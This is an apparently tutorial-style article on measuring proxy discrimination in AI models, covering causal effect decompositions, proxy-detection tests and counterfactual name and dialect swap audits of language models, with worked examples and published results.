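We need to define the effects before we can say how much of a gap each path carries. Let A be the cause under study, which changes from a₀ to a₁, and let M be its mediators. R(a₁) is the output when an intervention sets A to a₁. R(a₁, M(a₀)) is the output when A is a₁ but the mediators keep the values they would have had under a₀. E[·] is an average over the population.

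| Effect | Definition | Assumptions that are enough to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | Average R among people with a₁, minus average R among people with a₀ | A representative sample |
| Total effect | E[R(a₁)] − E[R(a₀)] | Random assignment of A, or data on every common cause of A and R |
| Spurious effect | Observed gap minus total effect | The same as for the total effect |
| Natural direct effect | E[R(a₁, M(a₀))] − E[R(a₀)] | No unmeasured common cause of any two of A, M and R |
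| Natural indirect effect | E[R(a₀, M(a₁))] − E[R(a₀)] | The same as for the direct effect |
| Path-specific effect | Average R with a₁ acting along chosen paths and a₀ along all others, minus E[R(a₀)] | The same again, and no variable after A at which a chosen path and another path divide |

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) first splits the observed gap into a total and a spurious effect, then splits the total effect into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect if A and M contribute additively to the output. If A and M interact, the total effect is the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from a₁ back to a₀.

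An observed gap of zero can hide a large effect. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that decides which teachers to fire. It fires 5.8% of teachers whether their classes started the year at a low level or a high one. But the school's location influences both the level of the class and the decision. In high-income neighbourhoods, the system fires a quarter of the teachers whose classes started at a low level. Few teachers there have such classes, so this has little effect on the overall rate.

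To find the total effect, Makhlouf and colleagues calculate the firing rate separately for each kind of neighbourhood and then average the two rates using each neighbourhood's share of all teachers:

Pr(fired | do(level = a)) = Σ Pr(fired | level = a, location = c) × Pr(location = c),

where the sum runs over locations c. If every teacher had a weak class, the system would fire 13% of them, and if every teacher had a strong class it would fire 4.4%. The total effect of having a weak class is therefore 8.6 points, and a spurious effect of the same size in the opposite direction conceals it.

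Direct and indirect effects are harder to estimate because they depend on R(a₁, M(a₀)), which combines one value of the cause with the mediators a person would have had under the other value. Nobody can observe this combination in a person. Makhlouf and colleagues note that even a randomised trial is not generally enough to estimate it if unmeasured factors influence both the mediator and the outcome.

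An indirect effect can also combine paths that we want to judge differently. In another of their examples, a person's gender influences a hiring decision through education and through hobbies. They treat the path through education as legitimate and the path through hobbies as discrimination, because a hobby mainly indicates gender. The natural indirect effect includes both paths. A path-specific effect can exclude the education path once the investigator has labelled education as resolving.

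### Two models with identical predictions

We can now describe two ways in which the lender's model might arrive at the drop of 0.30.

In version A, the model works out the probability *q* that the applicant belongs to group 1. This is 0.8 for residents of D and 0.2 for everyone else, which is correct because the groups are of equal size. The model then subtracts a third of *q*:

R = 0.767 − 0.10D − q/3.

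This gives 0.767 − 0.10 − 0.267 = 0.40 in the district and 0.767 − 0.067 = 0.70 outside it. Moving from an outside address to one in D has a direct effect of −0.10 and an indirect effect of −0.20 through the inferred group, because *q* rises by 0.6 and the model subtracts a third of that. The gap between the groups is 0.18, of which 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 passes through the inferred group and the remaining 0.06 comes from the direct effect.

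In version B, the model puts too much weight on the district but infers nothing about groups. It uses the original formula, R = 0.70 − 0.30D. It may have misread the district's number or learned from a year when residents had unusual trouble repaying.

Version A uses a stereotype and version B doesn't, yet they give every applicant the same prediction. Changing the district on any form changes both predictions by 0.30, so district swaps can't distinguish the two versions as long as the district is the only cue to the group. Swapping a second cue, such as a name, would give some evidence, since version A might use the name when it estimates *q*. But a model like version B could separately penalize certain names.

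Watching *q* while the model processes ordinary applications doesn't separate the direct effect from the indirect one either. That requires the model's prediction for a resident of D whose *q* indicates probable membership in group 0, and no application produces that combination because every resident gets a *q* of 0.8. An investigator has to create it by changing *q* inside the model, which is the purpose of interventions on a network's activations. With *q* held at 0.2, changing the district would lower version A's prediction by only 0.10.

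Whether a model relies too much on a proxy is a separate question from whether it relies on it through a stereotype. In version A, the part of the gap that runs through the inferred group equals the excess only because of the numbers chosen. A model that subtracted a sixth of *q* and used the district in no other way would lower its predictions for residents of D by 0.10, exactly what the evidence warrants, but the whole drop would come from treating them as probable members of group 1.

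The figure of 0.12 also depends on the contributions being additive. The paths group → district → inferred group → prediction and group → district → prediction split at the district. To isolate the path through the inferred group, we have to imagine that an applicant's district changes for the purpose of guessing the group but stays the same for every other purpose. Makhlouf and colleagues describe the general problem, called the recanting witness. Here the district is the witness, because it would have to take two values at once.

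This isn't a problem in version A, because we can average each contribution separately and add them up. Suppose instead that the model applied the penalty for group 1 only to residents of D. The answer would then depend on which particular people would have lived elsewhere if they had belonged to the other group, and no data could show that. Starting from the district is usually better than starting from the group, because an experimenter can change the district on the form.

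### Screening features one at a time

A real application contains dozens of features, and the investigator may not think of the one that matters. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for proxy capacity, or how well a feature reveals the group. The test looks for a single value or range of values that concentrates members of the group. It flags a feature if, for some such region,

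Pr(S = 1 | region) ≥ T, where T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is a Bayes factor, which is how many times more common the region must be among group members than among everyone else.

Living in D is four times as common in group 1 as in group 0, so its Bayes factor is 4. With B set to 3, the threshold T is 0.75, and the test flags the district because 80% of its residents belong to group 1. With B set to 19, the threshold is 0.95 and the test does not flag the district. Sharma uses both settings in different illustrations and leaves the choice to the organisation running the test, so the same district can count as a proxy at one lender and not at another.

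Fixing B rather than T makes the test equally strict for groups of different sizes. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, a fixed threshold of 0.95 would flag a feature only if one of its values were about 614 times as common inside the group as outside it.

Looking for the most revealing region also catches features that an average would miss. In one of Sharma's simulations, about 91% of people within a narrow range of a feature's values belonged to the group, but the feature's overall correlation with membership was only 0.02. In a census dataset, Sharma's test flagged being from China, India or Vietnam as indicators of whether someone was an Asian or Pacific Islander. Mutual information, a common measure of how much one variable reveals about another, ranked being from the United States above all three.

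Lenders often don't know their applicants' race and have to estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates make the group's share in every region look closer to its population average. In Sharma's example, a region where 95% of people belong to the group appears to have only 86%, so it falls below the test's threshold. Lowering the threshold can correct for this, but only if the errors are unrelated to the feature being tested. The correction fails for a postcode if race was estimated from geography, as would be the case for district D.

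Sharma works for Upstart, which runs a lending marketplace, funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods. Anyone can check the formula, so Upstart's financial interest matters mainly for the choice of B, since a lender that sets B high will find few proxies.

The test examines one feature at a time, and Sharma acknowledges that features that each pass it may still reveal the group together. Suppose five hobbies are each twice as common in group 1 as in group 0, and are independent within each group. Someone with one of these hobbies has a 67% chance of belonging to group 1, below even the lower threshold of 0.75. Having all five gives a Bayes factor of 2⁵ = 32 and a 97% chance of belonging to group 1. Two features that are uninformative separately can even determine the group together, if members of one group always have both or neither and everyone else has exactly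 one.

One remedy is to train a classifier to guess the group from the whole application. Sharma suggests doing this for a language model's input text, but hasn't tested it. Such a classifier would catch combinations of features, but it would also flag most long texts, because a page about a person's life nearly always reveals something about their background. And no test of capacity can distinguish version A from version B, or either from a model that ignores addresses.

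### Searching inside the program

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues look for proxies among a program's intermediate computations as well as its inputs. They check each step of the program against their two conditions for proxy use: association with the protected attribute and influence on the output.

They illustrate the idea with a bank that knows applicants' zip codes and how interested each applicant is in a loan. If the bank approves only people from mostly white zip codes, the step that checks the zip code is a proxy for race. If it approves people from a mix of zip codes unrelated to race, it still uses zip codes, but no step is a proxy for race. The bank could also disguise the first rule by offering loans to people with little interest in one, who would probably decline. Offers would then no longer correlate with race, so an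 audit of the outcomes would find nothing, but the rule would still contain the step that sorts people by the race of their neighbourhood.

Datta and colleagues measure association in both directions. For a step with result X and an attribute S, the association is

1 − [H(X | S) + H(S | X)] / H(X, S),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each perfectly predicts the other. The two-way requirement prevents the method from condemning every program that has a detailed input. A full zip code may predict race very well, but race doesn't predict a full zip code. To measure influence, they replace a step's result with the result for another randomly chosen person and record how often the final decision changes. Their algorithm goes through every step of the program and lists those that exceed a chosen threshold on both measures. A person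 then judges whether each use is acceptable.

To apply this to the lender, we suppose it approves anyone with a prediction of at least 0.55. In version B, the step that uses the district has an association of about 0.16 with the group. Its influence is 0.5, because a randomly chosen applicant has a different value of D half the time, and the decision then always changes. In version A, the step that computes *q* has the same association and influence. The separate deduction of 0.10 for the district has no influence, because it is never large enough to change a decision by itself. The search therefore finds a difference between the two versions that swapping the district could not reveal.

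However, it doesn't show that *q* is an estimate of the group. When the form has only one cue, *q* is just the district relabeled, and the association measure is designed to be unaffected by relabeling. The interpretation is more secure if the model combines several cues, because an estimate of the group should then be more strongly associated with the group than any single cue is.

Datta and colleagues tried the method on decision trees, which are programs that reach a decision by working through a series of simple questions. They trained one on census data, with gender removed, to predict income. Its first question was about relationship status, and two of the possible answers were "husband" and "wife". A tree trained on Japanese credit applications had an association with gender of only 0.005 as a whole, but its first question, whether the applicant was jobless, had an association of 0.020.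 They note that a lender might be able to justify that question, because having a job matters for repaying a loan.

They also prove that looking inside is unavoidable if we want a definition of proxy use with four reasonable properties:

- Using the attribute itself counts as proxy use.
- Replacing an input with a computation that perfectly predicts it doesn't make proxy use disappear.
- Adding an input that the program ignores makes no difference.
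- A program whose inputs are independent of the attribute has no proxy use.

No definition based purely on how outputs depend on inputs can have all four properties, because a proxy's influence may cancel out in the program as a whole. The paper's definition avoids this problem by referring to the steps in the program's text.

This dependence on the text is also the method's main weakness for language models. It requires full access to the program, and the number of combinations to check can grow exponentially. The implementation also misses proxies that consist of many separate steps, each with a weak influence. A language model spreads its computation over billions of numbers, so no single line of code estimates the group. Datta and colleagues expected that deep networks would need new ways of dividing a model into meaningful parts. The features that a sparse autoencoder extracts are one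 candidate for such parts.

### Models that also invent the mediators

A scoring model takes an applicant's district as given, but a language model asked to write a profile of a loan applicant may make up the district, the income and the repayment record. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, extends causal fairness analysis to this situation by replacing the real world's causal mechanisms with the model's own, one at a time.

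In the lender's case, the gap in actual repayment is 0.06. If the model supplies the predictions but the districts are real, the gap is 0.18. If the model also supplies the districts, and places 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 in D, the gap grows to 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. That is 0.18 more than the actual gap. Two thirds of this excess comes from putting too much weight on the district, and one third from exaggerating how segregated the groups are.

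Plečko applied the method to ten open-weight models and three large US surveys. A typical prompt gave a person's race, sex and age from the survey and asked for a short story that mentioned the person's education, their income and whether they smoked marijuana every month. A second language model then extracted these three values from the story. Plečko compared the direct, indirect and spurious effects of race or sex in the stories with the corresponding effects in the survey.

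In the survey, members of minority groups were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use marijuana monthly than white people of the same sex, age, education and income. In stories by Google's Gemma 3 27B, they were 4.3 points more likely to use it. The indirect effect through education and income was close to zero in both the survey and the stories. Plečko interprets this as a stereotype, which is plausible because the model's error is in the stereotypical direction and contradicts the survey data.

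Other errors don't follow any familiar stereotype. Minority respondents in a health survey had a higher risk of diabetes, with a direct effect of 5.7 points, but Qwen 3.5 27B gave white people the higher risk. Across the ten models, between 7% and 44% of the real effects that put the disadvantaged group in a worse position were reversed.

These prompts stated the person's race, so the results concern what a model associates with a group when told it directly, and they don't show that a name or a district would trigger the same association. If Plečko's graph had included the person's neighbourhood as a mediator, some of the direct effect might have become indirect.

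Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, use the same definitions to remove effects from generated text. The user chooses which effects to remove and may exempt some paths as a business necessity, the legal idea that an employer can sometimes justify a factor that disadvantages one group. For example, a user might remove the direct effect of sex on salary but keep the path through education. If sex affects education and education affects employment, a user who exempts employment must also exempt education to be sure that the permitted effects can be estimated.

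The method estimates a population model from survey data, alters it to remove the chosen effects, draws a set of attributes from the altered model and prompts the language model to write a story with exactly those attributes. When Okanović and colleagues removed every effect, the remaining gap between groups was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons, which covered four language models and five outcomes. The four models gave very similar results, but this reveals little about the models, since the method had already chosen the attributes for them. The method depends on representative data and a correct causal graph. A language model can propose the graph, but Okanović and colleagues warn that an expert may have to correct it.

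Okanović and colleagues also handle requests that run against the causal order, which Plečko's earlier framework leaves out. A user might supply an applicant's age, education, job and salary and ask the model to fill in the sex. A model that infers a group from a proxy also reasons backwards, from effect to cause, because group membership influences where people live and what they earn. The researchers remove the unwanted effects from the population model before conditioning on the details the user supplied. Once they have removed every effect of sex on education, employment and salary, these attributes give no information about sex among people of the same age, so the salary in the request no longer changes the answer.

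## Swapping the proxy while holding the rest of the input fixed

In a counterfactual swap, a researcher edits one feature of an input and compares the outputs. Economists used this method to study employers long before anyone tried it on language models.

### From employers to language models

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. To choose the applicants' names, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates for first names far more common in one racial group than the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African American in the records but didn't strike many people that way.

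Most job advertisements received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Researchers randomly gave one résumé in each pair an African-American-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with African-American names, so a white name brought 50% more callbacks, about the same increase as eight extra years of experience. Because the names were random, differences in the applicants' qualifications can't explain the gap.

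Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, ran a similar experiment on language models but swapped dialects instead of names. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. A tweet beginning "I be so happy" had a counterpart beginning "I am so happy". They inserted each text into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. For each adjective *x*, the score is the average over all pairs of

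log [ Pr(x | African American English) / Pr(x | standard English) ],

which is positive if the dialect makes the adjective more likely.

The models Hofmann and colleagues tested, up to GPT-4, associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid". In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models chose conviction 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the top adjectives were all positive. Asking a model directly about a group can therefore miss biases that appear when a proxy such as dialect is swapped.

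### The procedure

An audit of a language model now goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a cue and collect many examples of it. With one name per group, the peculiarities of that name are impossible to separate from the effect of the group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé summaries, uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender.
2. Build matched inputs that differ only in the cue. It is best to compare one name with another and to add a nameless version as a control, because a model may respond to the presence of any name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model rated a weak résumé lower with either a male or a female name than with no name, while another rated a strong résumé higher with either.
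3. Fix the outcome measure before seeing any results. The choice matters, as Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, point out. They cite an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which switching between rating applicants and ranking them had effects about as large as the demographic differences under test.
4. Randomise the order. If the model sees two candidates in one prompt, each should come first half the time, in case it favours a position.
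5. Run every input several times. Models can give different answers to an identical prompt, even at settings that are supposed to prevent this.
6. Subtract within each pair, average the differences and calculate an interval.

For the last step, let *Dᵢ* be the model's average output for pair *i* with one cue minus its average output with the other. If *D̄* is the mean of these differences over *n* independent pairs and *s* is their standard deviation, an approximate 95% interval is

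D̄ ± 1.96 × s / √n.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real entry-level jobs. The profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The model answered yes or no to offering each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, answered yes only for the white name in 953 pairs and only for the Black name in 443, so *D* is 1 in 953 pairs, −1 in 443 and 0 in the rest. The mean is 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, and *s* is 0.24, which gives an interval from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

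The formula treats the pairs as independent, but each job posting supplied four of them. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling whole postings, and they got the same interval.

### What newer models do

None of the thirteen later models in Gao and colleagues' audit significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of these results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the twelve later models with results for gender favoured women, while GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

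Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, and they suspect it was caused by the training that companies use to adjust a model's behaviour. They didn't test that explanation, and their older generation consists of a single model. The finding that newer models don't favour white names in this task is much better supported, because it holds for models from eight companies.

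Young and Matthews found even less of an effect in medicine. They tested 17 models on descriptions of patients in pain, varying race (four groups) and sex through either a label or a name. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. When the correction covered only the comparisons within a single model, a few differences remained significant, and these favoured Black patients. The choice of model and settings mattered far more. Depending on that choice, the same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

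The results for dialect are different. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate the same paired tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. All three gave the standard English versions higher scores for positive traits such as intelligence and lower scores for negative ones such as rudeness. The gap was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations for articulateness but negligible for determination.

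The gaps generally grew when the models rated both versions of a tweet side by side. DeepSeek-V3's average effect rose by about 52%. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more bias than they would expect from an audit of separate ratings.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt often increased the bias, especially in side-by-side ratings, and they present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Hofmann and colleagues asked models about African Americans, whereas Kondapally and colleagues told models which dialect a tweet was in. A model might avoid insulting a group of people but still rate a text lower when told it is in a stigmatised dialect.

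### Cues for the same group can give opposite answers

Auditors often test one cue and report the result as the model's bias towards a group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether one cue is enough to support that conclusion. They studied LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2, using 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks for medical, salary or legal advice. They chose questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on the user's race or gender.

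They conveyed race in four ways:

- a note giving the user's first name
- a translation of the question into African American English
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group
- an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male"

They used all of these except dialect for gender as well.

In eight of the nine combinations of the three tasks and three models, at least two cues for race gave gaps in opposite directions, with intervals that didn't overlap. The count was the same for gender. An audit with a single cue would have contradicted the direction most cues agreed on 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, but the disagreement shows that one cue can't substitute for the others.

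Tonneau and colleagues also measured how each cue shifted the answers compared with a prompt that had no cue. The type of cue mattered more than the race it conveyed. The shifts for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, while the shifts for users of the same race correlated at only about 0.66 across different types of cue.

One reason is that some cues reveal much more than others. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the race of users with Black cues, it answered "Black" for 99.3% of those with an explicit label. The figure was 8.6% to 35.6% for names (depending on the list), 9.7% for dialect, and under 2% for earlier conversations. A model that declines to guess may still have picked up on the cue. Cues also change other features of the prompt. Earlier conversations made the prompts harder to read by a standard formula, and the dialect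 translations made them easier. Readability predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model.

Explicit labels are convenient because they change little else in the input, but real users seldom state their race. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also found that highly explicit cues produce stronger bias than subtler ones. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that people actually use and reporting each result separately. An average across cues could be close to zero even if a model favours Black users under one cue and white users under another.

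The auditor should give most weight to the cues that will appear in the deployed model's input. Almost every application a résumé screener processes includes a name, while a chatbot's input may never include the user's name but does reflect how they write.

### A name signals more than race

Bertrand and Mullainathan specified that their effects concern the "racial soundingness of names". An employer who reads "Latonya" might infer that the applicant grew up poor, and react to that rather than to race.

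The names in their experiment differed by class. About 92% of babies with the white names had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61% for the African-American girls' names and 67% for the African-American boys' names. If employers were responding to class, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each race. Instead, the correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was slightly or moderately negative in all four combinations of race and sex. Among the white women's names, for example, Emily had one of the highest figures for mothers' education and the lowest callback rate, at 7.9%, while Carrie had the lowest figure for education and tied for the highest callback rate, at 13.1%.

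This counts against the class explanation, but it is a weak test. Each group had at most nine names, and with nine points a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of class. Bertrand and Mullainathan also assigned addresses at random. An address in a better neighbourhood raised callbacks, but it helped applicants with African-American names no more than it helped the others. If the names had mainly signalled poverty, a good address should have helped those applicants more.

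Names can also suggest age and region. Comparing a white name from the 1950s with a Black name from the 1990s tests age as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan limited this problem by taking both the white and Black names from babies born in one state between 1974 and 1979.

Using more names doesn't separate the effects of race and class. Tonneau and colleagues drew names from three sources with very little overlap, and the shifts in the models' answers had a correlation of about 0.99 across sources. This suggests that the peculiarities of individual names matter little, but all three lists could still mix race with class in the same way. It is better to match the names on parental education, birth year and region, or to vary class separately, for example through an address.

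Dialect is harder to isolate than a name because translating a request into another dialect rewrites the whole request. The translation changes the grammar and often the formality, and it may suggest a region. Hofmann and colleagues matched the meaning, which removes differences in topic but leaves these other changes.

### Answers also move under edits that shouldn't matter

If a model changes its answers to medical questions when an auditor changes the patient's gender, gender might not be the reason, because rewording a question can also change the answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) compared the two effects in *Compared to What?*, using DeepSeek-R1 and 919 exam questions. Changing the patient's gender altered 14.9% of the answers, and paraphrasing a sentence in each question, with the gender unchanged, altered 14.1%. The difference could easily be due to chance.

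Some researchers argue that every swap is a compound treatment, because it changes the wording along with the attribute. They propose comparing each swap with a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the text, since larger edits have larger effects. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, LLaMA-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text and 14% when it altered 60%.

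Yang and colleagues then repeated an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style on medical advice. Only 5 of their 120 tests showed a larger effect than the paraphrase did, and all 5 involved adding exclamations and other colourful language rather than changing gender. Comparing the edits only with repeated runs of the same prompt would not have been enough. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than random variation between runs could explain, but 12 of those 14 showed no more change than the paraphrase did.

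A paraphrase baseline can also hide a real bias if the auditor only counts changed answers. Suppose a model decides whether to offer an interview for each of 1,000 applications. Paraphrasing the applications changes 140 decisions, 70 from yes to no and 70 from no to yes. Changing the names from white to Black also changes 140, but 105 go from yes to no and only 35 from no to yes. The applications therefore get 70 fewer interviews with Black names than with white names, whereas paraphrasing leaves the total unchanged.

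The two measures can differ widely. Gao and colleagues found that LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different decisions in 3,643 pairs, or about 15%, but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points.

Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a test of direction whenever there is a reason to expect one. They gave Qwen3-32B biographies of professors and nurses, changed each person's gender, and asked for the person's profession. The model is

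Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the change in the log-odds of answering "professor", dᵢ is +1 if the edit made the person female and −1 if it made them male, and εᵢ is everything else. The estimate of β was about −0.5, so making a person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by half a unit. The effect was unmistakable statistically, but the model was usually so confident that its answer stayed the same. The gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase.

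The baseline can also be too high, because a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning of a medical case and make the model seem more sensitive to harmless edits than it is. A swap's real effect may then go undetected, so, as Yang and colleagues say, failing to exceed the baseline doesn't prove that the attribute has no effect.

### Templates can produce a bias of their own

Many audits use templates, which are sentences with a gap for the name of a group. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) filled templates with the names of six racial groups and had models classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. One template produces sentences such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons", which is neutral whichever group is named. For each group, they calculated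 how often the models wrongly classified a sentence as negative, then subtracted the average across all groups.

On one of the three sets of templates, most models wrongly labelled sentences about white people as negative more often than average. The pattern was weaker on the other two sets, but there too the models were less likely to wrongly label these sentences as positive. Taken at face value, these results mean that models trained mostly on English web text are prejudiced against white people.

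Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt it, and their explanation is markedness, the habit of mentioning a characteristic only when it differs from an assumed default. American writers often say "a Black president" but rarely "a White president", so a template that states the race produces unusual sentences for white people in particular. The researchers found similar oddities for groups whose gender or sexuality usually goes unmentioned. They couldn't test the explanation directly, because that would probably require training a language model from scratch on text that mentions everyone's race equally often.

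They suggest also running an unmarked version of each sentence, so that "a White CEO" can be compared with "a CEO". But readers and models won't always treat an unmarked CEO as white. Tonneau and colleagues' dialect test has the same difficulty, because it compares African American English with standard English that gives no sign of race.

Using names avoids the problem, because white people's names are common in text. None of the profiles in Gao and colleagues' audit stated a race, so markedness can't easily explain why the newer models favoured Black candidates.

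### What a positive result shows

If an audit still finds a gap after dealing with all these problems, it has shown that the cue affected the output for the model, prompt and inputs tested, but not that a stereotype about the group caused the effect.

When Tonneau and colleagues asked OLMo2-7B to guess users' race, it never identified the writers of African American English as Black. Yet dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in those of the other two models. It may have been responding to the unfamiliar grammar rather than to race. Similarly, Kondapally and colleagues asked the models to judge the tweets rather than the people who wrote them, so a high "incoherence" score might only mean that the model had trouble understanding the dialect.

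Hofmann and colleagues did more to rule out such explanations. They tested Appalachian English, another nonstandard dialect, and texts containing random errors. A general bias against dialects or nonstandard writing could not account for their results. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", were each enough to evoke the stereotypes. The adjectives also overlapped heavily with those that Americans had chosen for African Americans in a 1933 survey, which confusion about the grammar would not explain.

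This is strong evidence that the model associates the dialect with a stereotype, and it came entirely from changing inputs. But as with the two versions of the lender's model, such tests don't show whether the model infers the group or goes directly from the cue to the conclusion. They also don't show how much of any gap in outputs is warranted.

### Why one null result doesn't clear a model

A swap may show no effect because the cue was too weak. Bertrand and Mullainathan worried that some employers wouldn't notice a name or recognise the race it suggested, and the same can happen with a model. LLaMA-3.1 identified users with Black names as Black at most 11.2% of the time. An audit that used only names would also have missed most of the gaps that Tonneau and colleagues found with dialect.

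The test may also have been too small. Young and Matthews could show that any difference in the models' pain ratings was less than one point on a ten-point scale. But their smaller study of opioid decisions couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so they report that result as "no detected difference, not proof of none". The gap Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers was 3.2 points, so a bias six times as large could have gone undetected.

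Before claiming that a cue has no meaningful effect, an auditor should decide how large a gap would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval is smaller than that gap in either direction. This can take a lot of data. If the cue changes 6% of yes-or-no decisions, as it did for GPT-3.5-turbo, the auditor needs about 2,200 independent pairs to get an interval of plus or minus one percentage point. If it changes 15%, as it did for LLaMA-3.1-8B, the auditor needs about 5,800.

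Even a precise null result applies only to the task tested. A model may rate two tweets almost equally when given them separately but clearly favor one when given both together. Young and Matthews recommend auditing each configuration a hospital uses, because changing a model's settings can alter its decisions far more than changing the patient's race.

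## Judging whether the model relies on the proxy more than the evidence supports

Suppose an auditor finds that changing a patient's neighbourhood changes which of two patients a model puts first. The model may have drawn a sound inference, since where people live can be evidence about their health, or it may have given the neighbourhood far more weight than the evidence supports. The decision changes in both cases, so the auditor can't tell from the change alone which has happened.

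Economists face the same difficulty when they study employers. An employer who calls back fewer Black applicants might dislike them, or might hold an accurate or exaggerated belief about average productivity. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) show in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that many combinations of preferences and beliefs produce the same gap in callbacks. Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment could therefore show that employers discriminated, but not why. Telling accurate beliefs from inaccurate ones also requires data on real outcomes. Bohren and colleagues reviewed economics papers on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and found that only 6.7% allowed for inaccurate beliefs in their analysis.

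The psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model" of judgment separates a cue's validity, which is how well it predicts, from its utilisation, which is how much a judge uses it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. A model can rely on a proxy more or less than the proxy's predictive value warrants. Ignoring group differences can also cause errors. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of compulsory military service in the US, which applies to men but not women, so a model that gives the same answer about it for both is wrong.

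### How Wu and Xiao's audit works

An auditor seldom knows how much a real field ought to count. Wu and Xiao got around this by inventing the patients:

1. They generated patients in two groups, each described by twelve numbers in the main version. Eight are task fields, which determine the patient's true risk and don't depend on the group. The other four are proxies, which run higher in one group. The researchers set how much the proxies add to true risk, starting from nothing.
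2. They showed a model two patients and asked which one to prioritise. The prompt never mentioned the group. In the main tests it included eighty other patients with risk scores, from which the model could work out what matters.
3. They took the patient with the higher true risk, called the target, and replaced only that patient's proxy values, using first the values the target would have in one group and then the values for the other.
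4. They showed every version with the two patients in both orders.

The proxy-specific effect, or PSE, is the average change in the model's choices:

PSE = (1/n) Σ [zₚ(1) − zₚ(0)].

Here zₚ(1) is the share of the two orders in which the model picks the target of pair *p* when the target has group 1's proxy values, and zₚ(0) is the same share with group 0's values. If the model picks the target in both orders with group 1's values but in only one order with group 0's, the pair contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Wu and Xiao averaged over 99 pairs and multiplied by 100 to get percentage points.

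They then put two references through the same replacements. The full-information reference knows the true rule and always picks the patient at higher risk, so its PSE is zero when the proxies add nothing. The reference learner is a Bayesian linear regression, which predicts risk as a weighted sum of the fields and estimates the weights from the same eighty examples that the model sees. It assumes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and expects each weight to lie within a standard deviation of 1 around zero. Its best estimate of the weights is

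θ = (XᵀX + 0.25 I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where *X* holds the examples' fields, *y* holds their risk scores and *I* is the identity matrix. The 0.25 pulls the weights slightly towards zero, but eighty examples largely swamp it.

The learner is the fairer comparison for a model whose only evidence is the examples. The model relies on the proxy too much if the 95% interval for its PSE minus the reference's lies entirely above zero, and too little if the interval lies entirely below zero.

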